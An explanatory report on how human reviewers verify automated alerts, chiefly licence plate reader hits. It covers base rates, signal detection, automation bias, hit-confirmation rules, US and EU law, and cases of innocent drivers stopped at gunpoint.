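# Human verification of automated alerts at high volume: how checks fail and how to keep them real

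## What does a human check on an automated alert have to establish?

An alert is a message from an automated system saying that something it observed may need action. A camera system flags a number plate that is on a list of stolen cars, a face that resembles a wanted person's, or a shape in a school corridor that may be a gun. Software that monitors an AI program pauses the program before it deletes a database and asks someone whether to let it continue. All of these systems make mistakes, so the rules for using them usually require a person, the reviewer, to accept or reject the alert before anyone acts on it. This human check is called verification.

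Systems that run all day produce so many alerts that people struggle to examine them, and reviewers may just click to confirm them. But it is hard to tell whether a check has failed without first saying what it was meant to establish, and "is this alert right?" is several questions. Licence plate readers are a good example for separating these questions, because nearly every step between the camera and the police stop leaves something a person can inspect.

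### One plate alert, from camera to stop

A plate reader consists of a camera on a police car, pole or trailer, and software that processes its pictures. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025) describes the steps. The software detects a vehicle, finds the plate in the picture, separates the characters from the background and converts them into text. Some systems also identify the state that issued the plate. The software then compares the text with a list of wanted plates, called a hot list. A match, or hit, produces an alert on the screen in the patrol car. The alert typically includes the name of the list, an infrared picture of the plate and a colour picture of the vehicle.

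According to Virginia State Police policy (2025), the system compares the characters it has collected with those on a list compiled earlier. This comparison doesn't establish who is driving or whether this is the vehicle that somebody reported.

On the night of 30 March 2009, Denise Green was driving her burgundy Lexus, plate 5SOW350, through San Francisco. The plate reader on a passing patrol car misread her plate as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list. The picture was too dark and blurry to read. The two officers in the car already had a suspect in custody, so one of them radioed the hit for others to pick up and asked dispatch to confirm that 5SOW750 was wanted. Dispatch confirmed it and said the plate belonged to a grey GMC truck. A sergeant nearby saw Green's car and noticed that the first three characters matched. He followed it, and at one point waited right behind it at a red light,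 but never read the rest of the plate. When backup arrived, officers ordered Green out at gunpoint, and the sergeant had her kneel and handcuffed her. He ran her actual plate only after searching her and the car. This account comes from *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, revived her lawsuit.

### Four questions in one

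In Green's case, dispatch gave a true answer about a different plate. Four things must be true for a stop like hers to be right, and each needs its own evidence.

**Did the machine read the image correctly?** The reviewer has to look at the plate itself, or at a legible picture of it, character by character. AAMVA gives an example in which the software cannot tell a B from an 8 or a 6 from a G. The reviewer also has to check the issuing state, since two states can use the same characters. Comparing the text of the alert with the text of the hot-list entry cannot reveal a misread, because the software has already matched the two. The NOVA Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Policy*, which covers officers at a Virginia college, calls for "an independent comparison of the ALPR alert and the corresponding hot list notification". That comparison does little to catch a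 misread unless the officer uses the picture in the alert rather than the text.

**Is the database record still true?** A stolen car's entry can stay on the list after the owner gets the car back. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), an entry in the state database remains until the agency that made it removes it, and entries by the Los Angeles County sheriff have no automatic expiry date. The review counted 161 alerts over two months in which the reader had the plate right but the vehicle turned out not to be stolen. Checking the plate more closely would not have helped with any of them. These cases call for a new database query or for hit confirmation, which means asking the agency that entered the record whether it is still valid and matches the vehicle found. The Los Angeles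 County Sheriff's Department's *Field Protocols* list checking the plate image and querying the record as separate steps.

**Is this the right vehicle or person?** A license plate can be moved from one vehicle to another. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General also found 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. In such a case, even if the plate was read correctly and the record is accurate, the officer still does not know which car this is or whether its driver took the plate.

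A correctly read plate can also lead police to suspect the wrong car. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), a sergeant looking for a stolen black Suburban limousine saw a similar one and radioed in its plate, without using a plate reader. The plate came back to a Dodge Ram, so he suspected that a thief had switched the plates. The motor vehicle department had actually issued the family the wrong plates, with one digit off. The sergeant had read the number correctly and the lookup had returned the record filed under it, but the car was not the stolen one. The court pointed out that even if it had been, the theft was two nights old and the people inside might have had nothing to do with it.

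A human check has to establish whether the facts justify the planned action. About a dozen officers and a helicopter unit took part in stopping Hasmik Chinaryan, her teenage daughter and a friend, and officers ordered all three out at gunpoint. The officers later argued that they had been surer of having the right suspects than the police in Green's case. The Ninth Circuit doubted that and added that it would not have mattered, because greater certainty bears on whether to investigate but does not make a suspected car thief more likely to be armed. The court held that, at that stage of the case, suspicion of car theft alone was not enough to justify those tactics, and it left the final judgment to a jury. An alert is also a poor guide to what action is justified. Hot lists can include the cars of missing people as well as those of robbers, and in Los Angeles the alert does not immediately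 show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look it up.

An alert that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. If the vehicle doesn't match the record, the reviewer should recheck the plate. When the record was for a GMC truck and the car in front was a Lexus, the city's lawyers took the mismatch as a sign that the plates had been switched, which would be a further crime. It was equally a sign that the plate reader had made an error, and the Ninth Circuit thought it arguably called for more investigation.

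The same questions apply to other alerts, with adjustments. A face recognition system produces no string of characters to compare with the image, so the reviewer has to compare faces, and checking whether the machine is right is nearly the same as checking whether this is the right person. A gun detector's alert has no database record behind it. When an AI program is about to delete files, the reviewer checks its permission instead of a record, because the permission may have lapsed or may never have covered those files. In every case, the reviewer also has to decide whether the facts justify the action.

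### How many alerts are false

How much work these checks take depends on how often alerts are wrong, which is hard to intuit. Suppose that cameras read a million plates and that 200 of them belong to wanted vehicles. The system catches 95% of the 200, which makes 190 correct alerts and 10 misses. It also wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 of the remaining 999,800 plates, which makes about 200 false alerts, meaning alerts about a person, vehicle or event that is not what the system says it is. Reviewers therefore receive about 390 alerts, of which 190, or about 49%, are correct. This percentage is the system's precision. At one minute per alert, the checks take one person six and a half hours.

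About half the alerts are false even though the error rate is only 1 in 5,000, because that rate applies to plates nobody is looking for, and there are about 5,000 of those for every wanted one. If 2,000 of the million plates were wanted, the same equipment would give 1,900 correct alerts and the same 200 false ones, a precision of about 90%. With 20 wanted plates, it would give 19 correct alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of about 9%. To judge how far to trust an alert, a reviewer therefore needs some idea of how rare the wanted thing is, as well as how accurate the equipment is.

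The share of plates that the reader gets wrong is also very different from the share of alerts that are false, because a misread causes an alert only if the wrong string is on the hot list. If the reader misreads 1 plate in 20, and 1 in 1,000 of the wrong strings is on the list, a million plates produce 50,000 misreads but only 50 false alerts from them. (Both rates are invented, and the true ones will depend on the list and on which characters the software confuses.) Doubling the hot list would raise the 50 to roughly 100 with no change to the camera. Outdated records cause additional false alerts that have nothing to do with misreading.

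A misread of a wanted plate usually has the opposite effect and produces no alert. It counts among the 10 misses, which reviewers never see, so verification can remove false alerts but can't recover missing ones.

### What the reviewer adds

A reviewer can go wrong by rejecting a correct alert or by accepting a false one. The share of false alerts that the reviewer accepts is the false approval rate, and it gives the formula that matters most to the people who get stopped:

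wrongful actions = false alerts × false approval rate

With 200 false alerts, police stop 20 innocent drivers if the false approval rate is 10%, and 190 if it is 95%. The formula holds only if every approval leads to action and nobody catches the mistake later. It also covers only actions against the wrong target. Excessive responses to correct alerts, such as officers needlessly pointing guns at the driver of a car that really is stolen, need a separate count.

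A reviewer could get the false approval rate down to zero by rejecting everything, which would be useless. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing how well people tell a signal from noise, deals with this by splitting performance in two. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is how well the reviewer tells correct alerts from false ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying "match". Both come from the same two shares:

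d′ = z(share of correct alerts accepted) − z(false approval rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of correct alerts accepted) + z(false approval rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 90% is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer accepts false alerts as readily as correct ones. The reviewer leans towards rejecting alerts when the criterion is positive and towards accepting them when it is negative.

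Here are three hypothetical reviewers with the 390 alerts from the example. All have the same d′, about 2.56.

| Reviewer | Criterion | Correct alerts accepted | Correct alerts rejected | False alerts accepted | False alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.60 | 184 | 6 | 50 | 150 |
| Neutral | 0 | 171 | 19 | 20 | 180 |
| Strict | +0.60 | 143 | 47 | 6 | 194 |

The lenient reviewer catches 13 more wanted vehicles than the neutral one but also causes 30 more wrongful stops. Which is better depends on how much harm a stop does to an innocent driver and how much harm results from missing a wanted vehicle, so the choice is mainly a policy decision. An instruction such as "when in doubt, reject" moves a reviewer down the table but doesn't raise d′. Raising d′ requires something like a sharper picture or an independent source of information.

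The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice because a machine's answer can change a person's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 paid volunteers judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw the pairs without labels. The others saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the labels came from a computer or from another human. Each pair appeared with both labels, to different volunteers, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer. Volunteers accepted 25% of the pairs that really showed different people when the label was "same person", compared with 17% when it was "different people" and 19% when there was no label. They also accepted more of the true matches under a "same person" label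 than under a "different people" label, 72% against 66%. Sensitivity was 1.24 under "same person" and 1.38 under "different people", which was not a statistically significant difference. The criterion fell from 0.27 under "different people" to 0.05 under "same person".

So the volunteers were still looking at the faces, but they had started to require less evidence. They were members of the public filling in paper questionnaires with no time limit, and the size of the shift may well be different for trained staff. Still, any alert that reaches a reviewer as a "match" carries the same kind of label.

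The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows none of this. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 alerts, 950 correct and 50 false, and accepts 945 of the correct ones and 5 of the false ones. The approval rate is 95%, and 5 people suffer a wrongful action. A second reviewer receives 1,000 alerts, half of them false, and accepts 95% of each kind without looking. The approval rate is again 95%, but 475 people suffer a wrongful action. If the second reviewer received the first reviewer's alerts and was just as careless, the approval rate would still be 95%, and wrongful actions would fall to about 48 only because the system had produced fewer false alerts.

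The approval rate becomes informative once the alerts' precision is known. If only 49% of alerts are correct and a reviewer approves 95%, then at least 46% of all alerts are false ones that the reviewer approved, which is about nine in ten of the false alerts. A careful reviewer could not produce that record. But an organisation can't work out precision from its reviewers' decisions alone, because it also needs to know which alerts were actually correct.

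### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

A human check can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of examining the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights and described the use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces "vigilant information seeking and processing". The shortcut leads to two kinds of error, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes their definition of both. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the machine when it is wrong. A reviewer who approves a false alert makes a commission error. A patrol officer who stops watching for a stolen car, assuming the plate reader would have flagged it, risks an omission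 error. Verifying alerts does not protect against omission errors, because there is no alert to verify.

The effect can be large even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because these figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with unaided reading, some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers. The researchers also made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and a real product may well err at a different rate.

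Rubber-stamping is approving alerts without an examination that could have led to rejection. The term describes behavior regardless of belief, so a reviewer who distrusts the system may still rubber-stamp every alert because the screen shows no picture or a supervisor objects to rejections. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who only rubber-stamps has a d′ of zero, because they approve correct and false alerts at the same rate. The volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues were swayed by the labels but were not rubber-stamping, since their d′ stayed well above zero while their criterion shifted. They were swayed just as much when the label supposedly came from a human, which suggests that part of what is called automation bias is deference to any earlier answer.

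Whether a check "could have led to rejection" depends on what it is meant to establish. The dispatcher who looked up 5SOW750 for the San Francisco officers did check the record, and would have found out if someone had cleared it. But apart from the hint in the words "GMC truck", no result of that lookup could have revealed that the plate reader had misread a 3 on Green's plate as a 7.

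## What do the rules require before anyone acts on a hit?

US police have detailed rules for checking whether a database record is still accurate, but much looser rules for checking whether a machine read a plate correctly. The detailed rules come from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a national database of wanted and missing people, stolen vehicles, stolen plates, guns and other property. The FBI manages the database, but the agency that holds the warrant or took the theft report enters the record and is responsible for its accuracy. An officer in Ohio who gets a hit on a car stolen in Texas therefore has to ask the Texas police whether the record is still accurate.

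### Hit confirmation

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020), an agency must confirm a hit before taking any official action based on the record, such as arresting a wanted person or seizing a stolen car. Confirmation must establish that the record is still valid and matches the person or property found. It must also settle what happens next, such as whether the agency that entered the record will extradite the wanted person or how the stolen car will be returned to its owner. Agencies that enter such records must be able to answer confirmation requests at any hour, or arrange for another agency to answer for them.

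Police send an urgent request, which calls for an answer within ten minutes, when the hit is their only reason for holding a suspect. They send a routine request, which allows an hour, when they are already holding the person on local charges or have recovered property without a suspect.

The Illinois State Police's *LEADS Operating Manual Hit Procedure Chapter* (2021) sets the procedure for when nobody answers an urgent request about a hit from NCIC or LEADS, the state's own police database. Dispatchers wait ten minutes, resend the request with a copy to a supervising office, wait another ten minutes, and then telephone or radio the other agency. A driver held only because of the hit could wait 20 minutes before anyone calls the other agency.

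The ten-minute limit is also for a response, which can be a promise to answer later. Confirmation messages usually travel over Nlets, a network that links police agencies. In Nlets' *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)*, a response means either confirming the record or saying when the agency will confirm it. The reply codes are "yes", "no", "in process of being confirmed" and "valid but awaiting a decision on extradition". For routine requests, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hit Confirmation Policy*, a template for tribal police agencies, allows the promised time to be as late as 9 a.m. on the next working day, so an agency that receives a routine request on a Friday evening could promise an answer for Monday.

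The reliability of a confirmation depends on the information available to the person giving it. The standard request for a stolen vehicle must include a plate number or a vehicle identification number. The plate version has no field for the make or colour of the car the officer is looking at, although the sender can add remarks. The entering agency may therefore confirm a misread plate, as San Francisco's dispatch did in Denise Green's case.

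Hit confirmation can verify the record only if the person answering consults something other than the database entry that produced the hit, such as the warrant, the theft report or the court's file. The Justice Department template tells staff to use their agency's own records "as appropriate". If another agency handles confirmations at night, it works from copies or lists that the entering agency sends daily or whenever it clears a record. With a daily list, the night staff could confirm a warrant that a judge recalled that afternoon.

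The U.S. Department of Justice does not require confirmation for hits on records of investigative interest only, such as those on gang members, people considered violent and people under supervised release, because these records typically don't justify an arrest by themselves. Plate searches in Illinois also cover these files, so an officer can get a plate hit that no other agency has to confirm.

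Confirmation also doesn't show whether the driver did anything wrong. If a car has been missing for two years, the driver may have bought it in good faith. A confirmed record is then a good reason to recover the car, but officers need further evidence before they arrest the driver.

### Why a stop can come before the check

US police need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a possible crime, to stop a car and briefly hold its driver. An arrest requires probable cause, which takes stronger evidence. The Illinois State Police treat a hit alone as reasonable grounds for detaining people at the scene, but require documented confirmation from the agency that entered the record for probable cause. The NCIC time limits also fit this sequence of detention followed by confirmation, since the urgent request is meant for cases in which the hit is the only basis for a detention.

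So the ten-minute check can prevent a wrongful arrest, but it usually comes too late to prevent a wrongful stop, which may be the most dangerous part. When officers think a car is stolen, they may make a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup, point guns at the car and order people out. They can do all this before sending the request to confirm the hit.

There is a reasonable case for detaining first, because a stolen car may be gone in ten minutes and a short detention is a smaller intrusion than an arrest, at least when nobody draws a gun. The Illinois procedure also puts some quicker checks ahead of confirmation. The dispatcher compares the record with the officer's inquiry and drops the hit if they differ too much, for instance by three or more characters of a vehicle identification number. The dispatcher then reads out visible details, such as the car's colour and model, for the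 officer to check against the vehicle. If the record differs from the inquiry, the dispatcher has to say "no exact match" and stress the part that differs.

These quick checks rely on the inquiry being right, which is a reasonable assumption when an officer has read the plate and radioed it in. With a plate reader, the inquiry is the machine's reading, so only the description of the car offers a clue to a misread. The database returns the same message in both cases, but a hit is better evidence when an officer has read the plate than when only a camera has.

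That difference helps reconcile the Illinois procedure with Denise Green's case. The Ninth Circuit considered it well established that an unconfirmed plate-reader hit does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion for a stop, and the San Francisco defendants did not dispute this. In that case, confirming a hit meant two local checks, reading the plate by eye and asking the database whether that plate was wanted. Neither requires a call to the agency that entered the record.

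### Whose job the check is

San Francisco trained its officers to do both checks but had no policy on who should do them, and nobody read Green's plate in full before the stop. The city argued that the officer in the camera car was responsible for reading it and that the sergeant who made the stop could assume he had done so. The trial judge agreed, since the officer in the camera car had never said that he hadn't read the plate.

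The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Police may rely on what colleagues tell them, so if the first officer had misread the plate and reported his reading, the sergeant could reasonably have believed him. But the first officer never reported looking at the plate. The sergeant had time to read it himself and admitted that doing so would have removed his grounds for the stop. The judges left a jury to decide whether the sergeant had reasonable suspicion, whether the detention amounted to an arrest and whether the officers used excessive force, rather than ruling the stop unlawful themselves. The decision does not require every officer who makes a stop to read the plate personally. But a department that assigns the check to nobody can't count on a court to accept an officer's silence as proof that someone did it.

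The wording of a rule also determines how easily officers can comply without checking anything. A 2010 model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, quoted in a Ninth Circuit footnote, requires officers to verify the plate visually before a stop, and to verify its current status "when circumstances allow". The exception applies only to the database query, which makes some sense because an officer close enough to stop a car can usually read its plate, while a radio channel may be busy.

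The Los Angeles rule is looser. Officers "shall attempt to verify records obtained" before an investigative stop, according to the policy text quoted by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. An officer who tries to verify a record, fails, and makes the stop anyway has arguably complied. The sentence also doesn't specify whether verifying means reading the plate, querying the database or calling the entering agency.

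The Roseville Police Department in northern California has a dispatcher compare the picture of the plate with the hot-list entry, then contact the originating agency to ask whether the plate is still wanted. Officers look for the car in the area where the camera photographed it, read the physical plate and repeat it to dispatch. They may stop the car only once the department has confirmed that an active criminal violation is still associated with it. This closes the gap in the NCIC procedure, but the car can drive on while the dispatcher waits for an answer, so some wanted cars will presumably get away.

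The department also says an alert is never the sole justification for a stop, and requires officers to establish "independent reasonable suspicion or probable cause". But its listed steps allow a stop once people have confirmed the plate and the record, with no further observation of the driver. In practice the rule seems to require independent checks of what the alert reported, which is more than many rules require, but not separate evidence of a crime.

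### The penalty for acting on a stale record

When a skipped check or bad records lead police to make an unconstitutional search, US courts may bar prosecutors from using what the police found. The Supreme Court has twice declined to apply this exclusionary rule to arrests on warrants that no longer existed.

Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans in January 1991 for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, according to *Arizona v. Evans* (1995). The computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest, and officers found marijuana when they arrested him. A judge had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the police learned this only when they told the court they had arrested him. Seven of the nine justices held that evidence should not be excluded because of a court clerk's error. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct,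 and that court clerks would hardly be deterred because they have no stake in catching criminals. He added that the arresting officer had done what he was supposed to do. The trial judge had said the officer would have been derelict in his duty if he had not made the arrest.

In the next case, the police themselves made the error. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring, whom he knew, had come to the sheriff's department to get something from his impounded truck. The investigator had a clerk ask neighbouring Dale County about warrants. The Dale County clerk found one in the computer, and Coffee County asked her to fax a copy as confirmation. While she looked for the paper warrant, the investigator followed Herring out of the lot and arrested him, finding methamphetamine and a pistol. The Dale County clerk could not find the warrant, called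 the court and learned that it had been recalled five months before. She alerted Coffee County at once. According to Roberts (2009), in *Herring v. United States*, all of this took 10 to 15 minutes, but the investigator had already made the arrest.

The clerk first searched the database, which returned the same error that any other search of it would have returned. She then searched the paper files, which exposed the error because they were a separate source. If the investigator had waited for the fax, there would have been no arrest on that warrant.

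The Court nevertheless allowed the evidence, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that isolated negligence at some distance from the arrest does not call for excluding evidence, because exclusion would deter too little to justify letting a guilty person go free. He added that the Coffee County officers had done nothing improper. On this view, it is acceptable for police to request confirmation and make the arrest before the confirmation arrives, at least when another agency has reported an active warrant. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied for the dissenters that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to maintain their records, and that other remedies rarely work.

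Both sides were arguing about people who were found carrying something illegal. Excluding evidence does not help someone who is arrested by mistake and has nothing illegal on them. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his dissent in *Evans* that the worst effects of a database error fall on an innocent person whom police stop for a minor traffic offence. Such a person could sue, but Stevens assumed that an officer who reasonably relied on the computer would be immune, and a city is not automatically liable for its employees' mistakes.

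The majority opinions have limits. In *Evans*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that police cannot reasonably rely on a system that has no way to keep its records accurate and routinely causes false arrests. Roberts also left room for exclusion where police are reckless about their warrant records or make false entries on purpose. But a defendant using these exceptions needs to know how often the records are wrong. In *Evans*, the evidence was one clerk's estimate that such errors occurred perhaps once every three or four years, and Stevens noted that the clerk contradicted herself almost immediately.

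### European rules on reviewing hits

The European Union has gone further in specifying what a human review must involve, most clearly in a case about airline bookings. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national units, which automatically compare it with police databases and preset risk criteria. Staff must review each hit "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or other authorities.

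In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), but only on a narrow reading. The judges noted that individual review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches, which means a precision of at most about 17%. This is evidence that staff were not simply approving everything, but it does not show how many false hits they let through.

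The Court held that a country cannot satisfy the directive just by putting a person in the process. The national unit must give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. It must keep records of the processing so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because reviewers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make individual review pointless.

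The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is less specific about the reviewer's work. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4, the people assigned to oversight must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

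This last duty is odd because it falls on the supplier, which doesn't employ the reviewers or set their workload, and because it concerns what reviewers are aware of rather than what they do. A supplier could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, even though a reviewer could remember the warning and still approve every alert. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias, and the expected complexity of testing for compliance.

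Paragraph 5 is much more concrete. It bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Remote biometric identification means picking people out, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The rule does not cover plate readers or systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. The reason given for requiring two people in the law's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences.

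"Separately" could mean several things. Two reviewers might each examine the faces without knowing the other's answer, or one might open a case that a colleague has already marked as confirmed and click the same button. The paragraph does not expressly exclude the latter, although how much a second reviewer adds may depend heavily on which arrangement an organisation chooses.

EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is considered disproportionate. These areas include the uses in which a false match is most likely to end in an arrest or a refusal at the border. A country could therefore pass a law that drops the second reviewer for all police use, though the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

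The requirement does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, and the new date for this category of system is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the affected uses.

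### Do such rules make things worse?

All these rules assume that a person can do the checking. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. They defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it still reassures officials and the public. An agency can adopt a system that would otherwise look too unreliable, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When an error gets through, that person is blamed instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

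Ben Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises as requiring the institution to justify and evaluate the system, together with democratic review and approval. Under his proposal, an agency must show before adopting a system that it is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence for any human oversight the agency plans to rely on.

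His claim about human ability is probably too general. Much of the evidence behind it comes from tasks like predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the answer at the time. With a hit, someone can often find out whether it is correct before anyone acts on it. The Dale County clerk found the error in Herring's record within a quarter of an hour by opening a file and calling the court. Her check was sound, but it didn't prevent the arrest because the investigator did not wait for it. A rule can fix that by naming the source to consult and forbidding action until someone has consulted it. Dropping the human check while keeping the plate reader would only lead to more stops based on false alerts.

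This reply is strongest for plates and warrants. It is weaker for faces, where the reviewer often has the same two pictures as the machine and no record to check. It also doesn't answer the other half of Ben Green's argument, that human checking reassures people enough to keep a flawed system in use. The Roseville Police Department reports that 71% of its alerts for stolen or felony vehicles were misreads and that none of these led to a stop, and it cites its verification process when defending the system to residents. Whether residents should accept that reassurance depends on whether the checking is as good as the department reports. Green's proposal would make the department produce evidence of that before switching the cameras on.

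## What went wrong when plate-reader alerts led to stops of innocent people?

No public body counts how often US police stop innocent people because of a plate reader. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) used press reports and court records to identify at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. About a third of the mistakes were machine errors. The rest were human errors, such as entering the wrong information or misinterpreting what the system showed.

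The review is better evidence of how these stops happen than of how often. It covers only stationary cameras, so it leaves out readers on police cars, like the one that misread Denise Green's plate. The institute thinks its count of 27 is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. The share involving guns could be too high, because short, polite stops rarely make the news. The institute is also a law firm whose clients are suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers, so it has a side in the debate. Its online list has since grown to 37 entries, including one from Roseville, where police say they stopped nobody.

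Machine and human error are also harder to separate than they seem. When a camera misreads a plate and officers stop the car, someone has usually also failed to read the plate correctly. It is more useful to ask whether the plate reading, the record, or the link between the car and the crime was wrong, because that helps show what could have prevented the stop.

### Misread plates

On 11 February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a black Tahoe after a dispatcher said its plate was linked to a vehicle stolen in Little Rock. They ordered a couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed both while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The stolen vehicle's plate ended in Y and the Tahoe's in X, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026). The camera belonged to Flock Safety, the leading US supplier of plate readers.

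The officers discovered the error when one of them radioed the plate to dispatch, according to BroBible's *Arkansas Cops Order Family Out Of SUV At Gunpoint*. The check was quick, but two people were already in handcuffs. Officers behind a car can usually read its plate, so these officers could probably have radioed it in before the stop. San Francisco police made the same mistake with Green, and the city later settled her lawsuit for nearly $500,000, according to 2 Investigates' *Privacy advocate sues CoCo sheriff's deputies*.

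In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 on a license plate as a 2. The Institute for Justice reports that officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Reading the digit correctly would have removed the reason for the stop.

In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, officers held Brittney Gilliam and four children at gunpoint after an alert on her minivan, which the institute attributes to a misread plate. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The difference in vehicle type was another obvious clue, visible even to an officer who could not see the plate. Gilliam's own car had been stolen that February and reportedly turned up the next day. That may have added to the confusion, but it does not explain a stop over a stolen motorcycle.

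The Aurora police apologised in writing and pointed to how they train officers to approach suspected stolen cars. That training was part of the problem. If a department trains officers to draw their guns whenever a car may be stolen, officers who accept an alert will almost certainly do so, and any doubts they leave until after the stop will be resolved with guns already drawn.

Some plates are hard for people to read too. In York County, South Carolina, the sheriff's office blamed a misread on a tinted plate cover, and in Atherton, California, dirt covered part of the plate. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera misread the letter O as a zero, and officers held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. An officer may not be much better than the camera at telling an O from a zero. Agreeing with the camera because the plate could match the alert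 is a weak check, so the officer should treat such a plate as unverified, and can run both versions through the database or compare the vehicle's description with the record.

### Records that nobody cleared

On 6 August 2026, Amber Newell and her boyfriend were driving away from a police tow lot in Milwaukee when a Flock camera flagged her car. Milwaukee police had entered the car in the national database as possibly involved in a homicide. Newell had nothing to do with the killing, according to CBS 58's *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged*. Police had already stopped her at gunpoint on 27 July, with two children in the car. They seized the car, kept it for about a week and a half to examine it for evidence, and returned it without cancelling the entry.

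Officers in Brookfield, a nearby suburb, received the alert at 4:46 p.m. It was for a homicide suspect who might be armed, according to a press release from the Brookfield Police Department (2026). Officers found the car on Interstate 94, surrounded it with guns drawn and handcuffed the couple.

The Atlanta Focal, relying on an InvestigateTV review of dispatch records and body camera footage, lists several signs that something was wrong. Newell told an officer that she had just come from the tow lot. The car had a sticker from Milwaukee's evidence lot. The dispatch log showed that Milwaukee's entry described a Buick Enclave, while the plate belonged to a silver Chevrolet Traverse, the car in front of the officers. "We've just gotta go by what it says," one officer said. They let the couple go once Milwaukee called back to say it no longer wanted the car or the plate.

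Each of these signs was a reason to check the entry with Milwaukee, and the sticker and Newell's explanation even suggested what to ask. None of them proved that the entry was out of date. The Buick in the record might have been a careless description of the right car, and a car that has been through an evidence lot might be wanted again. But the officers also seemed to know that entries could be out of date, because on the recording they called the failure to clear them "a constant issue". An entry from an agency that often forgets to clear its records is weaker evidence than one from an agency that rarely forgets, even though both look the same on the screen.

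Brookfield's police chief, Christopher Garcia, said his officers "did not stop the 'wrong' vehicle", according to TMJ4's *Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert*. They did stop the car in the alert, and the camera had read its plate correctly, so checking the plate again would not have prevented the stop. Milwaukee police said their own staff had failed to remove the alert and that Flock was not at fault, according to FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*.

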